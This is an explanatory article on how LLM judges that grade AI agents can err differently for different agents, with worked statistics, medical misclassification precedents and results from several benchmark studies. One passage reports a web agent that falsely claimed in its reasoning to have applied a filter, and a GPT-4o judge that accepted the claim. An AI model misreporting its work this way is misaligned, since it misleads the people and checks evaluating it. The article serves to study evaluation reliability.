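# When an AI judge's error rate depends on which agent it is grading

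## How a judge's errors are counted

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, such as repairing a bug in a software project, changing a customer's flight booking, or posting an offer on a classifieds site. Human experts can judge whether the attempt worked, but they are slow and expensive. The usual alternative is hand-written rules, but Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) point out in *AGENTREWARDBENCH* that these rules take experts a long time to design and can miss valid solutions. Many developers therefore use a second language model, the judge, which reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the task succeeded or failed.

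Suppose a developer runs an old and a new version of an agent on the same tasks. One judge, with one set of instructions, passes 60% of the old version's attempts and 68% of the new version's. Concluding that the new version is better by roughly eight points assumes that the judge's flaws affect both versions equally. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, notes that teams rarely state this assumption. It fails when the judge makes different mistakes for different agents, which can happen even with a fixed judge because each agent produces different material for it to read.

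That material is the trajectory, the record of one attempt. For a web agent, Lù and colleagues define it as a sequence of browser views alternating with the agent's reasoning and actions, up to the final state of the page. A coding agent's trajectory contains the commands it ran, their output and the patch (the proposed code change) it submitted. Judges often receive only part of the trajectory. In Li's coding experiments, the judge gets the repository name, the text of the reported issue and the patch. In Li's customer-service experiments, it gets the company's policy and the whole conversation, including tool calls.

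To count a judge's mistakes, an evaluator needs a second verdict to hold against the first. This is the reference label, and it comes from human experts, from software tests or from a check on a database. It can itself be wrong, and wrong more often for some agents than for others. Taking it as given for the moment, here are 100 invented trajectories from one agent:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
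|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: success | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Reference label: failure | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The **true acceptance rate** is the share of successful trajectories that the judge passes, here 54 of 60, or 90%. Medical statisticians call it sensitivity. The **false acceptance rate** is the share of failed trajectories that the judge passes, here 10 of 40, or 25%. The **Youden index**, J, is the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate, here 0.65. W. J. Youden published it in 1950 to rate diagnostic tests. An equivalent formula is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where specificity is the share of failed trajectories that the judge rejects (Weisstein, *Youden's J Statistic*). J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes failures at the same rate as successes.

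In the table, 16 of the 100 verdicts are wrong, with ten wrong passes and six wrong rejections. The judged success rate is still only four points above the true one, 64% compared with 60%, because the two kinds of error partly offset each other, which they might not do with another agent.

Both rates take their denominators from the reference label, so a change in how often the agent succeeds does not by itself change them. Lù and colleagues score judges mainly by precision, the share of *passed* trajectories that really succeeded, because they have in mind people who collect successful trajectories as training data. In the table, precision is 54 of 64, or 84%. If the same judge graded a weaker agent, with 20 successes and 80 failures, at the same acceptance rates, it would pass 18 successes and 20 failures, and precision would drop to 47%. A difference in the true or false acceptance rate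 between two agents is therefore a sign that the judge errs differently on them, but a difference in precision is not.

### Two ways for error to depend on the agent

A judge has agent-dependent error when its error rates differ between agents. Statisticians call this differential misclassification. Li distinguishes two sources of it, and most of the confusion about the subject comes from treating them as one.

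One reason a judge's error rate can differ between agents is that the agents fail different mixes of tasks. Suppose a judge passes 10% of failures on easy tasks and 40% of failures on hard ones, perhaps because wrong answers to hard problems are harder to recognize. These rates are the same for every agent. The benchmark has 300 easy tasks and 150 hard ones. A weaker agent fails 120 easy tasks and 120 hard ones. The judge passes 12 of the easy failures and 48 of the hard ones, or 60 out of 240, so its false acceptance rate is 25%. A stronger agent fails only 10 easy tasks and 90 hard ones. The judge passes 1 of the easy failures and 36 of the hard ones, or 37 out of 100, so its false acceptance rate is 37%.

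A developer who checked this judge against the weaker agent's labeled failures would correctly record a false acceptance rate of 25%. That rate predicts 25 wrong passes among the stronger agent's 100 failures, but there are 37. The rate is higher because the stronger agent no longer fails the easy tasks, on which the judge was reliable, so its remaining failures are on the tasks the judge grades worst. The direction of the difference depends on the made-up numbers in this example. If failures on easy tasks were more convincing to the judge, the stronger agent would have the lower rate. The direction on real benchmarks has to be measured.

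The other source remains when the task is held constant. If both agents fail the same 50 hard tasks, and the judge passes 15 of the weaker agent's failures but 25 of the stronger agent's, task difficulty cannot explain the gap. The **same-task contrast** is how much more often a judge accepts one agent's failures than other agents' failures on the same task, which here is 20 percentage points. Li computes this contrast for both failures and successes, comparing each agent with the others on each task and then averaging over tasks with equal weight.

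A judge can show a positive contrast without favoring either agent, and in most setups it never learns which agent it is grading. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) notes that a judge reads trajectories rather than names, and that its errors can vary with the length of a trajectory, the family of task, the number of tool calls or the kind of failure. For example, two agents may both fail to fix a bug, but one submits a visibly broken patch while the other submits a tidy patch that handles every case but one. If such differences are consistent between two agents, the judge's error rates for them will differ too, even with every name removed.

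An evaluator can't identify either source from the overall rates alone. In the easy-and-hard example, a judge that treated the agents identically produced a 12-point gap. A judge that treats them differently can also produce no gap. If the stronger agent still has 10 easy and 90 hard failures, but the judge passes 1 of the easy ones and only 24 of the hard ones, the overall false acceptance rate is 25% for both agents. Yet on hard tasks the judge is much stricter with the stronger agent, passing 27% of its failures compared with 40% of the weaker agent's.

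According to Ameur and colleagues, many evaluations estimate a judge's two error rates once, on a hand-labeled sample, and then use them to correct the judged success rate of every agent. Using error rates measured on one agent to correct another's results is transported calibration. It works only if the error rates are the same for both agents or differ in ways that cancel. Both sources of agent-dependent error can break this condition, and large enough differences can rank the worse agent higher. If task mix were the only problem, an evaluator could in principle measure the judge's errors separately for each type of task and reweight them for the new agent. Reweighting by task can't correct differences that remain when both agents do the same task, unless the evaluator also knows which features of the trajectories cause them.

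### The medical precedent

Epidemiologists studied this problem long before language models existed. Bross (*Biometrics*, 1954) examined how misclassification, or putting people in the wrong category, affects comparisons of proportions, and Copeland and colleagues (1977) did the same for estimates of relative risk. Li credits both with a distinction the field still relies on. Misclassification that is equally likely in both groups usually shrinks the difference between them, while misclassification that is more likely in one group can push the difference either way. This is now textbook material. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* covers it under information bias and notes that the shrinking has exceptions. When an AI judge grades two agents, the agents correspond to the two groups of people,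 and task success corresponds to the disease.

Goldberg (1975), in *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias*, calculated how much realistic error rates bias a comparison of two proportions. Most of the bias came from the false-positive rates, especially the difference between them. That is a reason to watch false acceptance closely, but Goldberg was concerned with medical screening, where healthy people usually far outnumber the sick and false positives have the most room to accumulate. An agent that fails most of its tasks creates similar room for false acceptances. For an agent that solves 80% of its tasks, wrongly rejected successes account for more of the bias.

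A second medical literature is closer to the easy-and-hard example. Ransohoff and Feinstein observed in 1978 that studies of a diagnostic test could misrepresent its performance in practice if they included too narrow a range of people with and without the disease. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain why in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Many diseases are a matter of degree and are diagnosed using a cut-off. A test with some measurement error will mostly misclassify people near the cut-off, so the number of errors it makes depends on how many such people are in the sample. A pregnancy test appears more accurate in an antenatal clinic, where nearly everyone is either plainly pregnant or plainly not, than in the wider community, where some women are in the first weeks of pregnancy.

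Their hypothetical example shows how this can affect a decision. A family doctor reads that a new test for bacterial infection has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The study behind those figures compared infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from the orthopaedic clinic. If one in ten of the doctor's patients with symptoms has a bacterial infection, those figures imply that a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected. A second study, in the general population, finds 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which would reduce that chance to 50%.

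A judge validated on crude failures and obvious successes is like the blood test tried out in the hospital. The comparison is limited, because doctors can measure how close a patient is to a blood test's cut-off, but there is no agreed scale for how close a failed trajectory came to succeeding. The idea that strong agents' failures are "borderline cases" is therefore a hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

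### The benchmarks and the main study

Four public benchmarks supply most of the reference labels in this field, and they obtain them in different ways.

AgentRewardBench, from Lù and colleagues, contains 1,302 trajectories that four web agents produced on tasks from five older benchmarks. Six experts in web agents labeled the trajectories for success. A second annotator reviewed a subset and agreed with the first 89.3% of the time.

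SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real GitHub issues that human reviewers have screened. An agent submits a patch, and the reference label is whether the repository's tests then pass.

tau-bench puts an agent in the role of a customer-service representative for an airline or a retailer. Its reward, which serves as the reference label, depends on whether the database ends up in the correct state.

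tau2-bench also tests conversational agents, in what its designers call a dual-control environment. Work on judges has used its reward as the reference label in the same way.

Li's preprint of September 2026 is the most detailed attempt so far to separate task mix from error on the same task. It uses SWE-bench Verified, tau-bench and AgentRewardBench. In the largest part, judges grade patches for 250 SWE-bench Verified issues from 35 public submissions of mini-SWE-agent, a minimal coding setup that developers have run with many language models. The tau-bench part covers two agents, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 155 tasks with four attempts each. Li used four recent models as judges for these two parts: GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic. For AgentRewardBench, Li reanalyzed verdicts that the benchmark's makers had already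 released, from 15 evaluators on 1,106 of its trajectories.

The central test randomly reassigns agents' names among trajectories that share a task and a reference label. It does this 9,999 times, each time recording how much acceptance rates vary between agents. If the real variation exceeds that in nearly all the shuffles, task mix cannot explain it, because every shuffle preserves each agent's mix of tasks. Li also ran the test on simulated judges whose errors depended on the task but not on the agent. It gave a false positive in 5% of 200 runs, as expected for a test at the 5% level.

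This study warrants caution for several reasons. It is a single-author preprint with no published peer review yet. Li fixed the hypotheses before collecting the new verdicts, but did so in a private repository, so no outsider can confirm the order of events. The code and individual verdicts are also private. An outage cut off Claude Opus 5.5 after 7,653 of the 8,750 coding patches. Li had not yet read any coding verdicts when this happened, and moved the main coding analysis to the other three judges, all of which responded on 8,743 patches. The customer-service analysis kept all four judges.

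Li discloses that GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges, also helped substantially with the design, the analysis code and the writing. The verdicts are somewhat unstable. When the three remaining judges graded 100 of the same patches again, each repeated between 86 and 91 of its verdicts. Li added eight configurations of OpenHands, a different coding agent, but only after the first results were known and on the same 250 issues. A packet of 489 patches has been prepared for two human reviewers to check the coding labels, but neither has supplied a verdict yet.

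## When unequal errors change a ranking

Suppose the new version of an agent completes 50% of its tasks and the old version completes 45%. A judge passes 85% of each version's successes, but it passes 20% of the new version's failures and 35% of the old version's. Perhaps this is because the new version stops with an error message when it gets stuck, while the old one still writes a confident closing summary.

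Write p for an agent's true success rate, T for the judge's true acceptance rate on that agent and F for its false acceptance rate. The judge passes a share T of the successes and a share F of the failures, so the judged success rate q is

q = T × p + F × (1 − p) = F + J × p

where J is the Youden index, T − F. For the new version, q is 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.50, or 52.5%. For the old version it is 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.45, or 57.5%. The better version is now five points behind. Running more tasks would not help, because these are the rates the verdicts settle down to. A larger sample would only make the developer surer of the wrong order.

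### What it takes to reverse a gap

If the judge had the same error rates on both versions, F would cancel when the developer subtracted one judged rate from the other, and the judged gap would be J times the true gap. With F at 27.5% for both versions, J is 0.575 and the judged rates are 56.3% and 53.4%. The five-point lead shrinks to 2.9 points, but the better version still leads, as it always will when the error rates are equal and J is above zero. The smaller gap takes more tasks to detect, about three times as many if the two versions' results are independent.

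To see what unequal errors add, imagine that the judge had made exactly the same errors on the new version as on the old. The judged gap would then be J(old) times the true gap. The new version's actual judged rate differs from this imaginary one by some number of points, d, so

judged gap = d + J(old) × true gap

d = [T(new) − T(old)] × p(new) + [F(new) − F(old)] × [1 − p(new)]

Li states this identity for pairs of agent versions and describes it as the classical account of misclassification bias in new notation. In the example, T is the same for both versions, so d comes only from the difference in F. The judge's false acceptance rate is 15 points lower on the new version, and half of that version's attempts are failures, so d is −7.5 points. J(old) is 0.50, so half of the true lead, or 2.5 points, remains. Adding d gives the judged gap of −5 points.

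The ranking therefore reverses only if d favors the worse agent and is larger than J(old) times the true gap. Here the threshold is 2.5 points, and a small difference in error rates is enough to reach it. If the judge passed 30% of the new version's failures and 35% of the old version's, the two would tie at 57.5%. For versions that are truly one point apart, a difference of about one point in the false acceptance rates would also produce a tie. Developers often compare a version with its immediate predecessor, and the two can be close. In close pairs, as Li notes, d makes up most of the comparison error, which is the judged gap minus the true gap.

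If the new version succeeded on 80% of tasks, a 15-point difference in F would change the judged gap by only three points, while the same difference in T would change it by twelve.

Now swap the two false acceptance rates, so that the judge is more lenient with the better version:

| F, new version | F, old version | Judged rate, new | Judged rate, old | Judged gap (true gap: +5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
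| 27.5% | 27.5% | 56.3% | 53.4% | +2.9 |
| 20% | 35% | 52.5% | 57.5% | −5 |
| 35% | 20% | 60% | 49.25% | +10.75 |

In the last row, the judge accepts the failures of stronger agents more often, which is the case people usually worry about. As long as T stays the same, this leniency cannot put the weaker agent ahead, because d has the same sign as the true gap. But it exaggerates the gap, so an improvement of five points looks like one of nearly eleven, which matters to someone deciding whether the new version is worth its price.

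Unequal errors can change a ranking when the judge's leniency depends on something other than ability. For example, two agents might each succeed on 50% of tasks, with the judge passing 85% of each agent's successes. If one agent's failures are more polished, the judge might pass 35% of them, compared with 20% of the other's. The polished agent would then score 60% and the other 52.5%. Even if the polished agent succeeded on only 36% of tasks, it would still score slightly higher, at 53%.

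### Why a shared correction keeps the wrong order

The usual way to correct a judged rate is a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It consists of solving the first formula above for p:

corrected rate = (q − F) / J

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction for language-model judges and supplies confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from the labeled sample. With the right F and J for each agent, the correction recovers the true rates exactly. In the running example, it gives (0.525 − 0.20) / 0.65 = 50% for the new version and (0.575 − 0.35) / 0.50 = 45% for the old.

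It is hard to get the right F and J. Lee and colleagues assume that the chance of each verdict, given the true label, is the same in the labeled data as in the data the judge goes on to score. They allow the success rate to differ between the two. In a simulation, they fixed it at 50% in the scored data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labeled data. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, while the other methods they tried did not. This helps a developer whose labels come from a weaker agent. Lee and colleagues justify their assumption by pointing out that developers commonly use the same judge and prompting strategy on both datasets, but in the running example the assumption fails even though the developer does this. They also discuss a looser assumption, under which the judge's errors may depend on further features of a response, such as its length.

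Suppose the developer has only one set of error rates and applies it to both versions. Averaging the two false acceptance rates gives an F of 27.5% and a J of 0.575. The corrected success rates are 43.5% for the new version and 52.2% for the old, so the correction widens the old version's false lead from five points to 8.7.

A different choice of shared rates would not have rescued the order. For any F and J applied to both versions,

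corrected gap = [q(new) − F] / J − [q(old) − F] / J = [q(new) − q(old)] / J

F cancels when one corrected rate is subtracted from another, and dividing by a positive J cannot change the sign of the difference. The correction therefore keeps any number of agents in the same order and multiplies the gaps between them by 1/J. Trimming corrected rates that fall below 0% or above 100% can create ties but cannot reverse the order of two agents. A negative J would reverse the whole ranking, but it would also mean that the judge passes failures at a higher rate than successes, and few people would keep such a judge.

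Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the same cancellation and shows that the problem extends beyond the Rogan-Gladen formula. Any method that uses one calibration for both models, and gives the right answer when the judge's error rates are the same for both, must divide the judged gap by J. This also divides the gap's sampling error by J, so a wrong lead that was statistically significant before a shared correction will usually remain significant afterwards, apart from some extra uncertainty about J.

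Lee and colleagues report that their correction improved the ranking of chatbots in cases where the raw verdicts had distorted it. Applying the same straight-line correction to every chatbot could not have done that. Their experiment took six target models one at a time, estimating the judge's error rates on a random tenth of the human-labeled comparisons and testing the correction on the rest. This is good evidence for correcting a model with its own error rates, but it does not show what happens when the rates come from another model.

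### Borrowing error rates from the old version

A developer is likely to have labeled the old version's attempts months ago and to have no labels for the new one, which makes transported calibration tempting. In the running example, the old version's F is 35% and its J is 0.50. Applying these to the new version gives a corrected success rate of (0.525 − 0.35) / 0.50, or 35%, when its true rate is 50%. The old version's corrected rate is 45%, which is accurate, so the worse agent now leads by ten points.

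Li proves that the error in the new version's corrected rate is exactly d/J(old). The new version's judged rate is F(old) + J(old) × p(new) + d, by the definition of d. The correction subtracts F(old) and divides by J(old), which gives p(new) + d/J(old). In the example, the error is −7.5/0.50, or −15 points.

The raw verdicts showed a gap of −5 instead of +5, an error of ten points, so the correction did harm here, though it doesn't always. Transported calibration removes the shrinking caused by an imperfect judge but magnifies d. Comparing Li's two error formulas shows when this increases the comparison error. If d favors the worse agent, the correction increases the error exactly when the raw verdicts already have the order wrong. If d favors the better agent, the correction increases the error unless d is very small. With the false acceptance rates swapped, for instance, the raw verdicts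 overstate the five-point gap by 5.75 points and the corrected ones overstate it by 11.5.

Sampling noise makes this effect harder to observe in data. F and J are estimated from limited samples, and the correction divides the noise in those estimates by J(old) as well. Li points out that transported estimates are therefore noisier than raw ones even for a judge with no agent-dependent error. For real coding agents, the average comparison error rose, as expected, from 3.8 to 19.5 points, but some of that increase would have occurred even without agent-dependent error.

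Ameur and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the labeled sample can come from any mixture of agents. Write T(cal), F(cal) and J(cal) for the judge's rates on that calibration sample. As the samples grow, the corrected success rate of an agent *a* settles at its true rate plus a bias of

B(a) = { p(a) × [T(a) − T(cal)] + [1 − p(a)] × [F(a) − F(cal)] } / J(cal)

This is Li's d/J with the calibration sample in place of the old version. If *a* is truly better than *b*, the corrected order is wrong exactly when the difference in bias, B(b) − B(a), is greater than the true gap, p(a) − p(b). In the running example with averaged error rates, the bias is −6.5 points for the new version and +7.2 for the old. The difference of 13.7 points exceeds the true gap of five, so the corrected order is wrong.

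Ameur and colleagues assume that, once a trajectory's relevant features and true outcome are fixed, the judge passes it with the same probability whichever agent produced it. The formula for B(a) does not need this assumption, because it uses only the judge's actual rates on each agent, but the assumption explains those rates. An agent's T becomes the judge's average accuracy over the kinds of successful trajectory that the agent produces. A bias then requires both that the agent's trajectories differ from those in the calibration sample and that the judge's accuracy varies with the features on which they differ. For example, a judge that is excellent on short trajectories and poor on long ones can be biased when an agent's trajectories differ in length from the sample's, whereas a judge that is equally mediocre on every kind of trajectory will not be. The assumption can fail if the evaluator's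 list of features omits something the judge reacts to, in which case two agents with identical recorded features can still get different error rates.

A developer can't count on fixing the problem by asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote. Ameur and colleagues note that voting raises accuracies that are above 50% and lowers those below it. If a judge recognizes 80% of successes in short trajectories and 40% in long ones, taking the majority of three independent votes changes those figures to 90% and 35%, which widens the gap from 40 points to 54. If the judge had started at 95% and 80%, voting would have narrowed the gap.

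They also simulated a leaderboard of four agents, 250 times. To isolate the effect of borrowing error rates, they gave the shared correction the calibration population's exact rates instead of estimates. The correction never ranked all four agents correctly. The largest bias in any agent's estimated success rate was 24.5 points, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate 1.6% of the time. A shared correction cannot reorder agents, so the raw verdicts must also have had the order wrong in every run. Methods that used human labels for a random sample of each agent's own attempts kept the largest bias below 0.3 points.

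The data in this simulation are semi-synthetic, and Ameur and colleagues say that a test on real agents with live judges is still missing. The result shows how badly a shared correction can fail when the judge's errors vary as much as they do in this setup, but not how often errors vary that much in real benchmarks.

Fiedler gives an example with real verdicts, though on exam questions rather than agent trajectories. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A third model, Mistral Large, judged their reasoning with the final answer letter removed. Fiedler took the judge's error rates from labeled Qwen answers and applied them to both models, as if Qwen were the established model and Gemma a challenger with no labels yet.

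On the biology questions, Gemma was truly ahead of Qwen by 4.8 points. The raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49 points behind). The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Most of this difference arose on correct answers, so an evaluator who checked only false acceptance rates would have missed the main cause of the reversal. The judge passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but 75% of Gemma's, while its false acceptance rates were 61% for Qwen and 65% for Gemma.

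Giving each model its own error rates in the Rogan-Gladen formula removed the confident wrong answer, but the new interval was too wide to show which model was better. It ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead because the correction for Gemma divides by a number close to zero. A method that starts from labels for each model's own answers, and uses the judge's verdicts only to make the estimate more precise, got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead at about 15 points.

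The mathematics questions are in some ways more worrying because the judge looked acceptable on them. Its J was 0.52 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma, a difference within sampling error, and the two models were practically tied. Yet the raw verdicts put Gemma 4.6 points behind and the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, both with intervals that excluded a tie. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, and treating a bad value as a warning but not a good one as proof that the comparison is sound.

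### When the judge treats agents alike on every task

As in the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, a judge that treats agents alike on every task can still have different overall error rates for them. Such a judge can therefore change the agents' ranking, not just shrink the gap between them, and Li works out how.

Consider a task that both agents fail. The judge may well pass one or both attempts, but by assumption it is equally likely to pass either, so on average the task adds nothing to the judged gap. The same goes for a task that both agents solve. If only the new version solves the task, the judge passes the new attempt at that task's true acceptance rate and the old attempt at its false acceptance rate, and the expected difference is the Youden index for that task. If only the old version solves it, the same difference counts the other way. Hence

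judged gap = (tasks gained × average J on those tasks − tasks lost × average J on those tasks) / all tasks

where the gained tasks are those that only the new version solves and the lost tasks are those that only the old version solves.

The running example can arise as follows. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, both versions solve 35, only the new version solves 15, only the old version solves 10, and neither solves 40. The totals are 50 and 45, as before. If the judge's J is 0.6 on both the gained and the lost tasks, the judged gap is (15 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.6) / 100, or three points, which is ordinary shrinking from the true gap of five. But the tasks the new version gains may have been too hard for the old one, and they may also be hard to judge. If J is 0.3 on the gained tasks and still 0.6 on the lost ones, the judged gap becomes (4.5 − 6) / 100, or −1.5 points. The worse version then leads,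 even though the judge treats both versions the same on every task. If the two values of J were swapped, the judged gap would be six points, slightly more than the true gap.

So the judge's average quality over a whole benchmark can be misleading. Here, 75 of the 100 tasks have no influence on the expected gap, and a judge could be very accurate on those but useless on the 25 that decide the comparison. Close versions are again the easiest to misrank. With 15 tasks gained and 10 lost, the order reverses only if J on the lost tasks is more than 1.5 times J on the gained tasks. With 15 gained and 14 lost, a ratio of about 1.07 is enough.

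*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) describes an extreme case, in which a judge answers yes-or-no questions itself and marks another model correct whenever their answers agree. The judge gets 80 out of 100 questions right. Two stronger models get the same 80 right, plus five more for one and ten more for the other. The judge is wrong on those additional questions, so it marks the stronger model's correct answers as mistakes. When a stronger model gets a question wrong, the judge has made the same mistake and gives it credit. The model with 85 correct answers therefore scores 95, and the model with 90 scores 90.

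Dorner and colleagues prove that, when questions have two possible answers, a judge completely reverses the order of any set of models that get right everything it gets right. In Li's terms, J is −1 on every question that separates the models, although the judge applies the same rule to all of them. The assumption is strong, but they cite earlier work in which better classifiers mostly got right what worse ones did. The effect is weaker with more than two possible answers. They used Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of questions in the MMLU exam benchmark, to grade the ten models that led a public MMLU leaderboard in July 2024. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed. A judge that reads an agent's trajectory has more information than its own answer, and may recognize a solution it could not have produced. Experiments would have to show how much this helps on the tasks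 that separate two strong agents.

### How little overall agreement guarantees

Dorner and colleagues make fewer assumptions than Li, Fiedler or Lee and colleagues. They treat the judge as a black box and define its bias on a model as the judged success rate minus the true one. If the bias were the same for every model, the ranking would not change. In the running example, the bias is +2.5 points for the new version and +12.5 for the old, and this ten-point difference is more than enough to reverse the new version's five-point lead.

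Dorner and colleagues show that a judge's rate of agreement with human labels, which developers often cite in its defense, guarantees much less than it seems to. A judge that agrees with the labels 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and all of those errors could be false acceptances for one model and false rejections for another. That would raise the first model's score by ten points and lower the second's by ten. Without further assumptions, 90% agreement on every model therefore guarantees the right order only for models more than 20 points apart. For models one or two points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99%. This is a worst case, and real judges' errors are seldom distributed this way, but Fiedler's biology questions show that errors can put the better model at a disadvantage without anyone intending it.

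The judge's bias cannot change the ranking if, for every model in the comparison, the bias in its estimated success rate is less than half the smallest true gap between models. Labels for each model's own outputs can remove the bias, but Dorner and colleagues show that the judge can then save only a limited number of labels when evaluating frontier models. If the judge agrees with the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, its verdicts are worth at most a doubling of the labeled sample. This limit applies to any unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box, however many verdicts the developer collects.

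## Web agents graded by human experts

The formulas above show how unequal errors could affect a ranking, but it takes measurement to find out how unequal a real judge's errors are. For web agents, most of the evidence comes from AgentRewardBench, in which human experts graded every trajectory.

Lù and colleagues took 351 tasks from five benchmarks. WebArena uses copies of ordinary sites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. VisualWebArena adds tasks that depend on images. AssistantBench uses the real web, while WorkArena and the harder WorkArena++ consist of office tasks on ServiceNow, a commercial platform for IT and personnel departments. Agents attempted the tasks using the same software and one of four language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen2.5-VL. Llama cannot process images, so it skipped the 100 VisualWebArena tasks, and it timed out on two others.

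All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger agents have since replaced them. On the 300 tasks reserved for testing, Claude succeeded most often, at 33.0%, and Llama least often, at 17.0%, so the results come from agents that failed at least two-thirds of the time.

The experts saw each trajectory's screenshots, actions and written reasoning, and could open the website when the screenshots were not enough. The 89.3% agreement between annotators was measured only on GPT-4o's WebArena trajectories, so we can't use it to tell whether the experts were less reliable on some agents than on others. The experts read the same reasoning as most of the judges, so an agent that explained itself well could in principle have misled both.

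Lù and colleagues examined by hand how a GPT-4o judge went wrong. In one WorkArena++ task, the user asked the agent to apply a search filter containing a particular ID. The agent failed several times, then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded, although no filter was in place. The judge repeated this claim in its explanation and passed the trajectory. Examples like this show that an agent's account of its work can mislead a judge, but they don't show how often this happens or whether it happens more with some agents.

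The scores on WebArena give a first hint that it might. A GPT-4o judge that read a text version of the final page changed the four agents' success rates as follows:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | +9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | +7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | +5.2 |

The judge ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, although the experts scored Qwen nine points lower. A judge with the same error rates for every agent would overrate the weakest agent most, because that agent has the most failures to wrongly pass and the fewest successes to wrongly reject. Llama was the weakest agent, but the judge overrated it least. Either this happened by chance or the judge's error rates differed between agents.

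### Whose failures the judges accept

Li's reanalysis checked this on the same tasks. Of its 15 evaluators, 14 are language-model judges and one is the set of hand-written rules that came with the benchmarks.

All 15 judges accepted Llama's failures less often than other agents' failures on the same tasks. The difference averaged −6.7 percentage points, ranged from −11.3 to −0.9, and was distinguishable from zero for 12 judges. All 15 accepted Claude's failures more often, by an average of 5.0 points, with a range of 0.3 to 11.9, and the difference was distinguishable from zero for seven. They accepted GPT-4o's failures about as often as other agents'. Because each agent is compared with the others, part of Claude's positive figure comes from having Llama in its comparison group.

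Across the four agents, the contrast for failures tended to rise with the agent's success rate. The rank correlation was positive for all 15 evaluators and averaged 0.80. The contrast for successes tended to fall for 12 evaluators, but the average correlation was weaker (−0.43). The evaluators were therefore generally worse at telling successes from failures when the agent was stronger.

One would expect this pattern if stronger agents fail more convincingly, but four agents are too few to establish it. Four success rates can be assigned to four agents in only 24 ways, so even a perfect match between ability and leniency would arise by chance 1 time in 24, or 2 in 24 (8%) if a perfect match in the opposite direction also counts. The observed match was imperfect, and Li's exact p-value is 0.17 (4 in 24).

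Having 15 evaluators does not help much, because they all graded the same trajectories and several run on the same underlying model. Their unanimity is good evidence that something about Llama's failures made them easier to reject, but it does not show whether the cause was Llama's low ability, its writing style or its lack of vision. Distinguishing these causes requires more agents, and Li later tested the pattern on 35 coding agents.

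The evidence is also weaker when each evaluator is considered separately. In Li's name-shuffling test, nine of the 15 evaluators showed agent-dependent error at the usual 5% level, where about one false alarm would be likely even if every evaluator treated the agents identically. Five evaluators, all language-model judges, still showed it after a correction that requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. Li had decided in advance to count agent-dependent error as established on a benchmark only if at least half of the language-model judges showed it, so five of 14 was not enough.

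Overall false acceptance rates differed more visibly between agents. The GPT-4o judge that read a text version of the final page passed 4.7% of one agent's failures and 17.9% of another's. But these rates also depend on which tasks each agent failed, and on this benchmark the choice of tasks counteracted the differences between agents.

### An opposite pull from the tasks

Judges more often marked a failed attempt as successful when at least one other agent had solved the task. Averaged over the 14 language-model judges, the false acceptance rate was 12.4% on tasks that no other agent solved and between 23% and 26% on the rest.

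A weaker agent fails more of the tasks that others can solve, which raises its overall false acceptance rate. In same-task comparisons, judges were more lenient with stronger agents, which has the opposite effect.

One explanation is that failures on solvable tasks are near misses. An agent that finds the right product and puts it in the cart but never pays leaves a trajectory that looks much like a successful purchase. Li warns against inferring this from the data, because another agent's success is evidence about the task and doesn't show how close this attempt came.

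The five source benchmarks also differ in how often agents succeed and how often judges accept failures. When Li adjusted for the agent and the benchmark, the relationship shrank by about half. It stayed positive for all 15 evaluators but was distinguishable from zero for only four. The relationship is reversed among coding agents, so it doesn't hold for judges in general.

The pattern still matters for comparisons on this benchmark, which depend heavily on the tasks that one agent solves and the other fails. Judges did worse on those tasks, with a J of 0.55 compared with 0.67 on the rest. When only one agent failed, they passed its trajectory 21.8% of the time, compared with 13.0% for failures on tasks that both agents failed. They recognized successes about equally well whether one or both agents solved the task.

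Mistaken expert labels could explain some of this. Suppose both agents solved a task, but an expert wrongly marked one attempt as a failure. It would look as if only one agent had solved the task, and a judge that correctly passed both attempts would seem to have accepted a failure.

### What happened to the comparisons

Four agents form six pairs, so 15 evaluators give 90 comparisons. After correcting for multiple tests, Li found 10 comparisons in which the judged gap between the agents differed from the experts' gap by more than ordinary shrinking could explain. Simulated judges whose errors depended on the task but not on the agent produced about four such comparisons on average, and rarely more than eight.

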